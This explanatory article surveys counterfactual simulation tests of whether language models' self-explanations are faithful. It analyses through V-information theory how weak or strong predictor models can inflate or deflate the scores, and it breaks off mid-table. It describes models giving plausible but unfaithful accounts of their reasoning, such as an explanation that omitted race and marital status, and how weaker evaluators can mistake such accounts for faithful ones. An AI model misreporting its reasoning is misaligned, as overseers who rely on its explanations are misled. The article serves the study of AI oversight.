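# Whether a weaker predictor model can reliably measure the faithfulness of a stronger model's self-explanations

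## How an explanation is scored by what it lets another model predict

Counterfactual simulation tests whether an explanation of a language model's behaviour is true to that behaviour. The model under examination is called the *reference model*. An evaluator shows one of its answers, together with its explanation, to a *predictor* (some papers call it a simulator) and asks what the reference model would answer if some details of the question were different. If the predictor does better with the explanation than without it, it has probably learned something from the explanation about how the reference model decides. The predictor can be a person, but researchers now often use a second language model, which is cheaper. The score depends on the predictor as well as on the explanation, and the predictor is often weaker than the reference model. It is an open question how much the score reveals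 about the explanation itself.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Chatbots give reasons for their answers, often without being asked. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) call these reasons *self-explanations*, because the model that produced the answer also justifies it. In earlier work on explainable AI, a separate model or algorithm usually wrote the explanation. A self-explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Madsen and colleagues warn that a convincing but wrong self-explanation gives people unsupported confidence in the model.

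The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of current language models favours plausibility.

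In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example of a plausible explanation that fails to predict another of the model's answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. This implies that pork belly would also be hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered no when they asked whether it was. Its first answer therefore did not come from a general rule about pork in Morocco.

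Researchers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model's actual reasoning, because they have no readable record of that reasoning. Madsen and colleagues describe this ground truth as inaccessible, since the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog that the true causes of a behaviour are usually unknown, so researchers cannot check an explanation of it directly. They have to use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

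Madsen and colleagues' own proxy is a consistency check. After a model rejects a résumé, they ask it to change a few words so that it would accept the résumé, then submit the edited version in a fresh session to see whether the answer changes. The best-known proxy, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, plants a misleading cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If the model switches to that option and its explanation leaves out the cue, the explanation is unfaithful. This test worked well on older models, but in a summary of their research on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that recent models no longer reliably fall for such cues, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call this the vanishing signal problem, because the test cannot measure faithfulness once models stop making the mistake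 it relies on. Scoring an explanation by what it helps another model predict does not depend on a mistake, which is much of the method's appeal.

### The test on one patient

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions.

The reference model reads a description of a man between 40 and 50. He has non-anginal chest pain (a kind not typical of heart trouble), no chest pain during exercise, and normal blood sugar, cholesterol, blood pressure and resting electrocardiogram. A flat ST segment in the heart tracing is less reassuring. The model answers that he does not have heart disease. It explains that his type of pain substantially lowers the probability of coronary disease and that the absence of pain during exercise is a good sign. It adds that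 normal blood pressure and cholesterol make clogged arteries less likely, and that a flat ST segment means little on its own. It ends by listing the most important factors as type of pain, no pain during exercise, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar.

The *counterfactual* is a changed version of the same input. The man is identical except that he has borderline high cholesterol and high blood pressure.

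The predictor now has to guess, under two conditions, what the reference model will answer about the second man. In the baseline condition, it sees both descriptions and the answer "no" for the first man. In the other condition, it also sees the explanation and the list of factors. The instructions describe the reference model as a doctor whose reasoning may differ from the predictor's own beliefs, and ask the predictor to simulate the doctor. The reference model then answers the question about the second man itself, and the evaluator checks both guesses against that answer.

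Mayne and colleagues include this case as an example of the prompt and don't report its outcome. If the reference model again answers "no", a change in the predictor's guess from "yes" without the explanation to "no" with it counts in the explanation's favour, and the opposite change counts against it. If the guess is the same both times, the explanation doesn't affect the score, even if it gave the predictor useful information.

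The explanation in this case is consistent with either prediction. Both changed features are on the list of important factors, which suggests "yes", but two unchanged features rank above them, which suggests "no". Predictors have to weigh these two considerations and may do so differently.

In another case from Mayne and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted from 1994 US census data that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation named her occupation as the dominant factor and did not mention race or marital status. The counterfactual was a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education. The explanation would lead a predictor to predict another "yes", since the occupation had not changed, but Sonnet 4.5 answered "no". Mayne and colleagues class the explanation as highly misleading because all five of their predictors got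 the answer wrong when given it.

### From predictions to a score

One pair of questions proves little, because a guess between two options is often right by luck. The evaluator therefore repeats the procedure over many pairs and computes the predictor's accuracy in each condition. The *simulatability gain* is the difference:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A predictor that already does well without the explanation has little room to improve. To allow for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

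NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the reported accuracy, averaged over five predictors, was 74.00% without the explanations and 81.38% with them, a gain of 7.38 percentage points. The error without explanations was 26.00 points, so the NSG is 7.38 divided by 26.00, or 28.4%. The predictors got about 260 of every 1,000 predictions wrong without explanations and about 186 wrong with them. The difference of 74 is a net figure, so the explanations could have corrected 74 errors and caused none, or corrected 100 and caused 26.

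An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. A score of 1 may be unattainable in practice, because no predictor can perfectly predict a reference model that answers the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest attainable score for two models by sampling their answers repeatedly and assuming a predictor that always picks the most likely answer. Such a predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

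The division also makes NSG more sensitive to small fluctuations in accuracy when the predictor is already good. One extra point of accuracy adds about 4 points of NSG when the baseline is 74%, but 20 when it is 95%. Mayne and colleagues caution that the choice of predictor, counterfactuals and dataset is critical for this reason.

### What Mayne and colleagues measured

The study covers 18 reference models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They range from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to the largest commercial models their developers then offered. The five predictors are gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All but gpt-oss-20b are also reference models.

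The questions come from seven datasets. Three are medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), three cover employment, income and bank marketing, and one, Moral Machines, presents dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. Every question has two possible answers. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals from each dataset and randomized whether the reference model answered before or after explaining.

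The researchers took most of their counterfactuals from real data. For the six tabular datasets, each counterfactual is another row of the same table that differs from the original in at most two features. Changing one feature by hand can produce people who could not exist. An earlier method applied to these datasets produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A reference model's answer about such a person may reveal little about how it treats ordinary cases. Moral Machines has no fixed features, so for that dataset they paired generated scenarios that involve the same types of people in different numbers.

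All 18 models had positive gains, from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% (rounded to 11–37% in the abstract). The table shows six of the 18 rows from Mayne and colleagues.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73 | 69.51 | 3.78 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37 | 81.19 | 10.82 | 36.5 |
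| Gemma 3 12B | 71.64 | 81.21 | 9.57 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50 | 82.05 | 9.55 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00 | 81.38 | 7.38 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62 | 79.68 | 8.06 | 28.4 |

The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, more capable models do not consistently score higher. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, has the highest NSG, well above that of Claude Opus 4.5. Either the small model explains itself more faithfully or the score reflects something besides faithfulness, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.

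NSG also varied widely by subject. Across all reference models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on Moral Machines. Some combinations of model and subject had a clearly negative NSG. On Moral Machines, the explanations of Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so predictors would have done better to ignore them. Mayne and colleagues state that NSG is an average-case measure and may not give enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

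The newest of these models were from late 2025, and the researchers queried the commercial ones in January 2026, so the exact percentages apply to that generation.

### How the baseline came, went and returned

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two experiments for testing explanations with human subjects. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, as the paper defines it, the person also sees the output and has to say what must change in the input to get a different output.

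Later researchers kept the name but reversed the task, so that the evaluator chooses how to change the input and the person predicts the output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran this version with human participants and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for machine learning models before. Changing the input is useful because an explanation of the original answer may simply contain that answer.

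Chen and colleagues brought the test to explanations in free text. In their standard illustration a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has given the reader a false picture of the model. (The "no" would be correct about penguins, but the test concerns the model's behaviour and not the facts about birds.)

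They turned this into a measure called *precision*. A language model first writes several counterfactual questions for each explanation. A reader then judges whether the explanation, taken with the original question and answer, implies an answer to each of them. Where it implies none, the question drops out. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's real one:

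precision = number of matching answers / number of counterfactuals to which the explanation implies an answer

Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues considered low. It also did not correlate with how plausible readers found an explanation. To check the measure, they made models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the measure can at least detect explanations for an answer the model did not give. They also tried language models in place of human readers, and found GPT-4's judgements close enough to people's to be used instead.

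Precision has no baseline, however. It measures how often the reader is right with the explanation, but not how often the reader would have been right without it. Requiring the explanation to imply the answer partly addresses this, but Chen and colleagues let readers fill in missing steps with common sense, which is often enough to predict the answer by itself. In the later study by Mayne and colleagues, predictors with no explanation were right between 64% and 75% of the time, depending on the reference model. Leaving out the baseline can also hide differences between models. With explanations, the predictors were about equally accurate on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 3 12B, at just over 81%, but Gemma's explanations added more because its baseline was lower.

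Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how much better the predictor does with the explanation than without it, a comparison that Hase, Zhang, Xie and Bansal had used in 2020. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also has a language model predict another model's answers without and then with an explanation, and reports the difference in exact matches and word overlap.

### Why the predictor is often the weaker model

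Cost is one reason to use a modest predictor. With eighteen reference models, 7,000 pairs and two conditions, each predictor has to make 252,000 predictions, and providers of large commercial models charge for every one. Mayne and colleagues' tally of predictor errors covers about 122,000 pairs for each of the three predictors with freely available weights, and fewer than 20,000 for each of the two commercial ones. The paper gives no reason for the difference, but cost is a likely one.

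A developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to use as the predictor. People also want explanations partly to oversee systems whose work they could not easily check themselves, and in that setting the reader is expected to be weaker than the model that wrote the explanation. A score from a very capable predictor might show that the information is in the text without showing that the intended reader can use it.

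A predictor can be weak in two senses. It may be less capable overall than the reference model, as GPT-5 mini is compared with GPT-5.2, or it may be worse than other predictors at this particular task, regardless of the reference model. The five predictors in the study were all more capable than Qwen 3 0.6B, yet some were much worse than others at predicting answers. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five was state of the art, and that a more capable predictor might extract more from an explanation or need it less, so greater ability could raise or lower the gain.

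Two errors follow, and the heart patient example illustrates the one that inflates the score. Suppose the reference model answers "no" for nearly every patient who has no chest pain on exercise, and almost nothing else affects its answer. Its explanation, which lists five weighted factors, misdescribes this. Suppose also that the predictor tends to answer "yes" whenever blood pressure rises. The explanation says that the type of pain matters most, and the patient's pain has not changed, so the predictor switches to "no", which matches the reference model's answer. The gain goes up because the explanation has corrected a poor predictor, and any sensible cardiology note might have had the same effect. Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility using explanations written by other models, and the self-explanations kept a small advantage over them.

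The score can also be too low. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it but useless to a human reader. They treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the reader is a person, and Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), extend this idea to language-model judges. In both versions, a true explanation gets no credit if the reader cannot apply it, if the predictor would have been right without it, or if the predictor does not use it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation.

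Evidence from August 2026 suggests that these concerns arise in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports tests with five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B up to Claude Opus 4.8, on explanations by two Qwen models before and after training. Explanations from before training gave no uplift. Those from after training helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, so a team that tested only the weak predictors would have judged the training a success. The paper attributes the harm to confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, which were often wrong. It suggests that different tasks may explain why its results differ from Mayne and colleagues' positive ones.

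## Why the same explanation can score differently with different predictors

In the August 2026 tests, weak and strong predictors got opposite results from the same explanations, so the difference came from each predictor's prior knowledge and its ability to use the text. A branch of information theory measures how much information a reader of limited ability can get from a text, and that amount depends on the reader.

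### Information for a limited reader

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It sets no limit on the reader's computing power, which can give odd results. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though a real reader without the key could learn nothing about the plans from them.

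Decrypting the messages adds no information in Shannon's sense, because no computation on a message can increase the information it contains about something else (the data processing inequality). But a real reader can't use that information until the messages are decrypted.

Xu and colleagues' alternative starts from a *predictive family*, written V, the set of prediction rules that the reader can use. Each rule takes an input, or a blank in place of one, and assigns a probability to every possible outcome. V might be all linear rules, or all the rules that a neural network of a certain design can learn. The family must also allow the reader to ignore the input, a condition called *optional ignorance*. If one rule in V can produce a certain set of probabilities, another must produce those same probabilities whatever the input.

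*V-entropy* is the uncertainty that remains when the reader uses the best rule in the family. A rule's penalty on each case is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true outcome. The penalty is 0 bits if the rule was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the outcome a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%. V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve:

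H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all rules f in V

Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f, given input x, assigns to the true outcome y. *V-information*, or usable information, is the amount by which the input lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, V-information is the same as Shannon's measure. If V contains only ordinary ways of processing language, an encrypted message has almost no V-information about the opponent's plans, while the decrypted message has plenty. Xu and colleagues therefore say that computation can create usable information. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. An explanation can help a predictor in the same way, even if a reader with unlimited computing power could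 have worked out everything in it.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured a difference in how much information language models and people can use from real text. They estimated how much Etsy product listings reveal about whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the information that language models could use rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use.

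### The gain as conditional information

A predictor always receives the explanation along with other input, so the score should measure only what the explanation adds to that input.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) solved the same problem in another field. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal representation of a word to find out whether the representation contains, for example, the word's part of speech. They used to compare this probe with one trained only on a baseline, such as the word's identity. A representation that contained only the information missing from the baseline would score worse than the baseline, even though it adds information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore gave the baseline to both probes. On ELMo, an early language model, this halved the apparent advantage of one layer over the next in coarse part-of-speech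 information, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

The quantity they estimate is *conditional V-information*. With B for the baseline and E for whatever comes on top of it, the formula is:

I_V(E → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, E)

In counterfactual simulation, B is the original question, the reference model's answer to it and the counterfactual. E is the explanation, and Y is the reference model's answer to the counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues' predictors receive B both with and without the explanation, as the formula requires. The difference between the two conditions estimates conditional V-information if the evaluator scores predictions by the logarithmic penalty, and is the simulatability gain if the evaluator scores them as right or wrong. The counterpart of NSG is I_V(E → Y | B) / H_V(Y | B), the share of the uncertainty remaining given B that the explanation removes.

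Accuracy is the cruder measure because it ignores confidence. If an explanation raises the probability a predictor gives to the correct answer from 55% to 95%, it removes 0.79 bits of uncertainty but doesn't improve accuracy, because the predictor was already right. A rise from 49% to 51% removes only 0.06 bits but turns a wrong prediction into a right one. A predictor whose probabilities are often near 50% can therefore show a sizeable accuracy gain from explanations that add very little information.

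Every term in the formula depends on V, the family of allowed predictors, so an explanation has no score until someone chooses V. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately make no claim about which family is correct, and advise choosing it for reasons outside the theory. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* makes one such choice by restricting V to people or language-model judges. V should resemble human overseers if the aim is to find out whether they can use the explanations, but there is no equally obvious choice for finding out whether the explanations are true.

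### REV and the information in a written rationale

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) applied conditional V-information to free-text *rationales*, which are written reasons for an answer. Their baseline is a *vacuous rationale*, a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained two copies of T5 Large, a language model, to predict the answer. One copy saw only the vacuous sentence, and the other also saw the rationale. The rationale's score is the log-probability of the answer under the copy that saw the rationale, minus its log-probability under the copy that didn't.

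One question was how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, and the answer was "bark". A human-written rationale that described a bark as the sharp cry of a dog, fox or seal scored 2.11. The sentence "Bark is covering", which came from a database of general statements and presumably refers to trees, scored −4.37. Over 250 answers, the human rationales averaged 1.14 and unrelated sentences like this one averaged 0.26. Two older metrics based on accuracy gave high scores even to the unrelated sentences.

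Chen, Brahman and colleagues also varied the predictor, scoring rationales from four sources with T5 Large, T5 Base, BART Large and GPT-2 Large. T5 Large extracted the most information from the rationales, but all four models ranked the sources in the same order, as did human judges who rated 230 of the examples. This gives some support to using a modest predictor to compare explanations, even if the size of its scores means little. However, all four models had received the same training on human-written rationales, which probably made them more alike than two language models that an evaluator only prompts.

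REV measures how much a rationale adds in support of an answer, whether or not the answer is right or the rationale factually correct. GPT-3 answered 77% of one set of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, 59%, but their rationales had similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99). REV doesn't measure faithfulness, because a model could choose its answer for one reason, write a good argument for it on other grounds, and still get a high score. Counterfactual simulation makes it harder to score well this way, because the predictor has to anticipate what the reference model will answer to a different question.

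### What the gain is made of

Harder does not mean impossible, because an explanation can improve predictions in several ways and the score adds them all together:

gain = M + K + C + D − L

The table explains the five parts, with invented examples from the heart disease questions.

| Part | Contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M: facts about the reference model | The explanation reports how this model decides | "I answer no whenever there is no chest pain on exercise" |
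| K: task knowledge | It teaches the predictor something about the subject | "Non-anginal pain seldom comes from the heart" |
| C: computation | It carries out a step that the predictor would have got wrong | "Taken together, these six findings put the risk below average" |
| D: correction of biases | It offsets one of the predictor's bad habits | "No single test settles the matter", read by a predictor that changes its answer too readily |
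| L: losses | The predictor overlooks or misapplies part of the explanation | The explanation states a rule, but the predictor does not apply it to the second patient |

This breakdown is an accounting scheme, and an evaluator cannot work out the five amounts from the gain alone. One sentence can also contribute to several parts. For example, "Non-anginal pain seldom comes from the heart" is task knowledge, but if the reference model relied on that fact, the sentence also describes how the model decided.

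Only M bears directly on faithfulness. It is negative if the explanation makes false claims about the reference model and the predictor relies on them. K, C and D can be large even if the writer of the explanation knew nothing about the reference model. Task knowledge helps because capable reference models are usually accurate on the subject, so a predictor that learns some cardiology also predicts their answers better. Mayne and colleagues keep their counterfactuals close to the original question partly for this reason. They argue that with distant counterfactuals, the test would depend more on the reference model's knowledge of the world and less on its stated reasoning.

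Computation is the part most like the decrypted message. A predictor may have all the facts and still combine them wrongly, so an explanation that combines them correctly can improve its guess without telling it anything new about the reference model. L works in the opposite direction, because a predictor that cannot follow a faithful explanation may gain nothing from it. The gain can therefore be positive or zero without the same being true of M.

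### An invented example with two predictors

In this example with invented numbers, a reference model answers questions about heart patients, and two predictors try to predict its answers to 1,000 counterfactuals. Without an explanation, the weak predictor, meaning the one less accurate on this task, is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%.

There are two sets of explanations. The first is medically sound but unfaithful, because it describes how a good cardiologist would weigh the findings rather than how the reference model reached its answers. The second is faithful and describes the rule the model follows, including a few places where it departs from good medicine.

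| Explanations | Predictor | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful but medically sound | Weak | 60 | 75 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Unfaithful but medically sound | Strong | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful | Weak | 60 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Faithful | Strong | 80 | 92 | 12 | 60 |

The unfaithful explanations cut the weak predictor's errors from 400 to 250 because they provide cardiology knowledge that it lacked, and the reference model's answers usually match good cardiology. They don't help the strong predictor, which already had that knowledge. An evaluator with only the weak predictor would report an NSG of 37.5%, slightly above the highest that Mayne and colleagues measured for any of their 18 real models, and would mistake the unfaithful explanations for highly faithful ones.

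Both predictors are more accurate with the faithful explanations than with the sound ones, by 5 points for the weak predictor and 12 for the strong one. In NSG, the differences are 12.5 and 60 points, respectively. The 5-point difference is not a clean estimate of M for the weak predictor, because that predictor may also learn less cardiology from the faithful explanations than from the sound ones.

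The weak predictor's ranking can also reverse. Suppose the reference model's rule has two steps and the weak predictor often gets the second one wrong, so that it reaches only 70% accuracy with the faithful explanations. The unfaithful set would then score higher, with an NSG of 37.5% against 25% for the faithful set. The ranking was the same across the four models in the REV study, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this will always be so.

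For the faithful explanations, gain and NSG rank the two predictors differently. The weak predictor improved by more points (20 against 12), but the strong one eliminated a larger share of its errors (60% against 50%). Anyone comparing scores across predictors has to decide which measure matters, and neither isolates M.

### A predictor that needs no explanation

A predictor can also be too strong to measure faithfulness, so the strongest one available isn't always the best choice. If a predictor already gets every counterfactual about the reference model right without help, no explanation can improve its predictions, however faithful. The gain is then zero, and NSG is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

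If the reference model always gives the same answer to the same question, its answer to the counterfactual depends only on the counterfactual, which is part of B. A family V that contains every possible rule includes the one the reference model follows, so H_V(Y | B) is zero and an explanation cannot reduce it. In Shannon's sense, therefore, even a perfect explanation of such a model adds no information to the baseline. Counterfactual simulation can measure only the information that an explanation gives to a limited predictor.

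The ideal predictor that Mayne and colleagues assumed for their upper bounds on NSG would be useless in the actual test because it makes the same prediction with and without the explanation. Every explanation would therefore get an NSG of zero, even if the reference model's answers were inconsistent.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) derives a related limit for decision-making. An agent given the input features, a model's prediction and an explanation of it can do no better than the best performance possible from the features alone. Explanations are useful because real agents fall short of that best performance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents a newer theory of information for observers with limited computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power can calculate exactly how an environment will develop, whereas a limited one has to learn what kinds of objects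 it contains and how they behave. An explanation gives a predictor a similar shortcut, a short rule in place of the reference model's billions of calculations, which a predictor able to run those calculations doesn't need.

Between the two extremes, a stronger predictor can raise or lower the gain. Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to a family never raises its V-entropy. This holds with and without the explanation, so both terms of the subtraction can fall as the predictor gets stronger, but the theorem does not determine which falls further. In the invented example, the gain from the faithful explanations shrinks from 20 points to 12 with the stronger predictor, and it would shrink to zero with a perfect simulator.

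"Stronger" therefore covers two things that affect the test differently. Skill in the subject and in reading reduces K, C, D and L, which improves the test. Knowledge of the reference model's habits reduces M too, because the explanation then repeats information the predictor already has. The best predictor would match the reference model's medical knowledge, read carefully, and have no particular knowledge of how that model decides. A copy of the reference model has the first two qualities if the model is competent, but it may also be able to answer the counterfactual using only its own judgement.

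### Where prompted models depart from the theory

V-information can never be negative because of optional ignorance, which means that a predictor free to ignore the explanation can always do at least as well with it as without it. Simulatability gains can be negative, as they were for Gemma 3 12B on Moral Machines. The evaluator in these studies prompts one fixed model instead of searching a family of predictors for the best one. A false explanation may mislead that model, or a long one may distract it from the question, and it can't reliably ignore explanations that make its predictions worse.

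Mayne and colleagues interpret a negative NSG as a sign that the explanations are actively misleading. That is often the natural reading, but the score can also be negative because the predictor misapplies true explanations. A negative score with several different predictors is therefore better evidence against the explanations than one with a single predictor.

Training a predictor on many of the reference model's answers would bring the test closer to the theory, but it could also give false explanations high scores. Suppose the reference model decides each case on either chest pain or blood pressure, and its explanation always names the wrong one. A trained predictor would soon learn to reverse the explanations, so their V-information would be as high as that of true ones. A prompted predictor that takes the explanations at face value would predict badly, so in this respect it would be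 the better test of faithfulness.

Training the predictor would not guarantee that it learns the best rule either. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that with large language models, we can only assume the trained model is the best in its family. Zhang and colleagues note that estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is zero, and they treat any estimate under 0.01 bits as zero.

In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompting could replace training. They gave a model a few worked examples, either with the inputs or with blanks in their place, and compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer. They used this to measure how hard individual questions are and did not study explanations. Their eight models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards. Estimates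 for the same questions from different sets of examples had an average correlation of 0.55. The smallest model's estimates were much noisier than the largest one's, and models with similar designs and training agreed with each other most. A weak prompted predictor may therefore add noise to the score as well as bias, and agreement between two related predictors provides less confirmation than agreement between two unrelated ones.

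V-information also fits a prompted predictor poorly because it assumes a reader who has already found the best rule for this particular reference model and is limited only by its predictive family. A prompted predictor has seen just one of the reference model's answers, so it lacks facts about the model as well as computing power. A faithful explanation is meant to supply those facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) comes closer to this case by defining information relative to a single agent's beliefs. On that view, an explanation's value depends on what the predictor already believed about the reference model.

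Finally, the theorem about larger families applies only if one family contains the other. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were trained separately, and neither contains the other's rules. The one with higher overall accuracy can still be worse on some kinds of question, or have a tendency the other lacks. Mayne and colleagues observed one such tendency in their small open models, which were more prone to change their answer when shown a counterfactual.

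## How an explanation can help by correcting a weak predictor's own errors

If a predictor expects too many changes, an explanation can raise the predictor's score just by making it predict fewer. In an appendix on predictor strength, Mayne and colleagues measured how often each of their five predictors overpredicted changes, with and without explanations. They also found that the weaker predictors, meaning those that were less accurate than the others on this task without explanations, gained more accuracy from them.

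### Accuracy and gain by predictor

The table gives the published accuracies and gains, along with the NSG that follows from them.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 11.9 | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 11.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 23.5 |
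| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 4.8 | 23.3 |

The three weaker predictors gained more than twice as many points from explanations as the two stronger ones. NSG, which accounts for how many errors each predictor made without explanations, narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because explanations fixed about a third of the weaker predictors' errors and less than a quarter of the stronger ones'.

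With only five predictors, this is a contrast between two groups rather than a smooth trend. Within the weaker group, Gemma 3 27B had both the best baseline and the highest NSG. The groups also differ in other ways, since the three weaker predictors are open models with at most 32 billion parameters and the two stronger ones are commercial.

Mayne and colleagues are not concerned about such shifts because the five predictors rank the reference models in a similar order. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but they also report that the best models' explanations fix roughly a third of incorrect predictions, and that figure depends on which predictors they averaged.

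### Whether the two groups predicted the same models

The published comparison doesn't use the same reference models for both groups of predictors. Each weaker predictor has roughly 122,000 pairs, close to the 126,000 that all 18 reference models would provide. GPT-5 mini has 19,771 and Gemini 3 Flash has 19,722, close to the 21,000 that three reference models would provide.

The stronger predictors' figures almost certainly cover only GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. Another table in the paper counts predictions by reference model, and these three have between 30,000 and 35,000 each. The other 15 models have at most 21,000 each, which is as many as three predictors could make. Cost is unlikely to be the reason for leaving those models out, because Mayne and colleagues' main results include all five predictors on all 18 models.

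In this sample, then, GPT-5 mini was predicting either its own answers or those of closely related models. This could have raised its baseline, but Gemini 3 Flash, which comes from another developer, had an even higher baseline on the same models.

The main results allow a fairer comparison because they give the average accuracy of all five predictors for each reference model. Subtracting the contribution of one group of predictors from that average leaves the contribution of the other group.

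| Reference models | Predictors | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | Three weaker | 66.7 | 78.1 | 11.4 | 34 |
| All 18 | Two stronger | about 77 | about 81 | about 4 | about 17 |
| GPT-5 models only | Three weaker | about 67 | about 79 | about 13 | about 38 |
| GPT-5 models only | Two stronger | 78.7 | 83.7 | 5.0 | 24 |

The figures marked "about" are estimates because some predictions are missing and the published averages may weight the reference models slightly differently. They still show that the unequal samples made predictor strength seem to matter less than it did. Across all 18 reference models, the weaker predictors' NSG was about twice the stronger predictors' NSG.

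### False changes

A *false change* is a prediction that the reference model will switch its answer when it actually keeps it. Since every question has two possible answers, the only other error is a *missed change*, where the reference model switches but the predictor expects it not to. Mayne and colleagues reported the rate of false changes among the pairs where the reference model kept its answer.

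| Predictor | False changes without explanation (%) | False changes with explanation (%) | Fall (points) | Share of false changes removed (%) | Share of all errors removed (NSG, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 47 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 49 | 33 |
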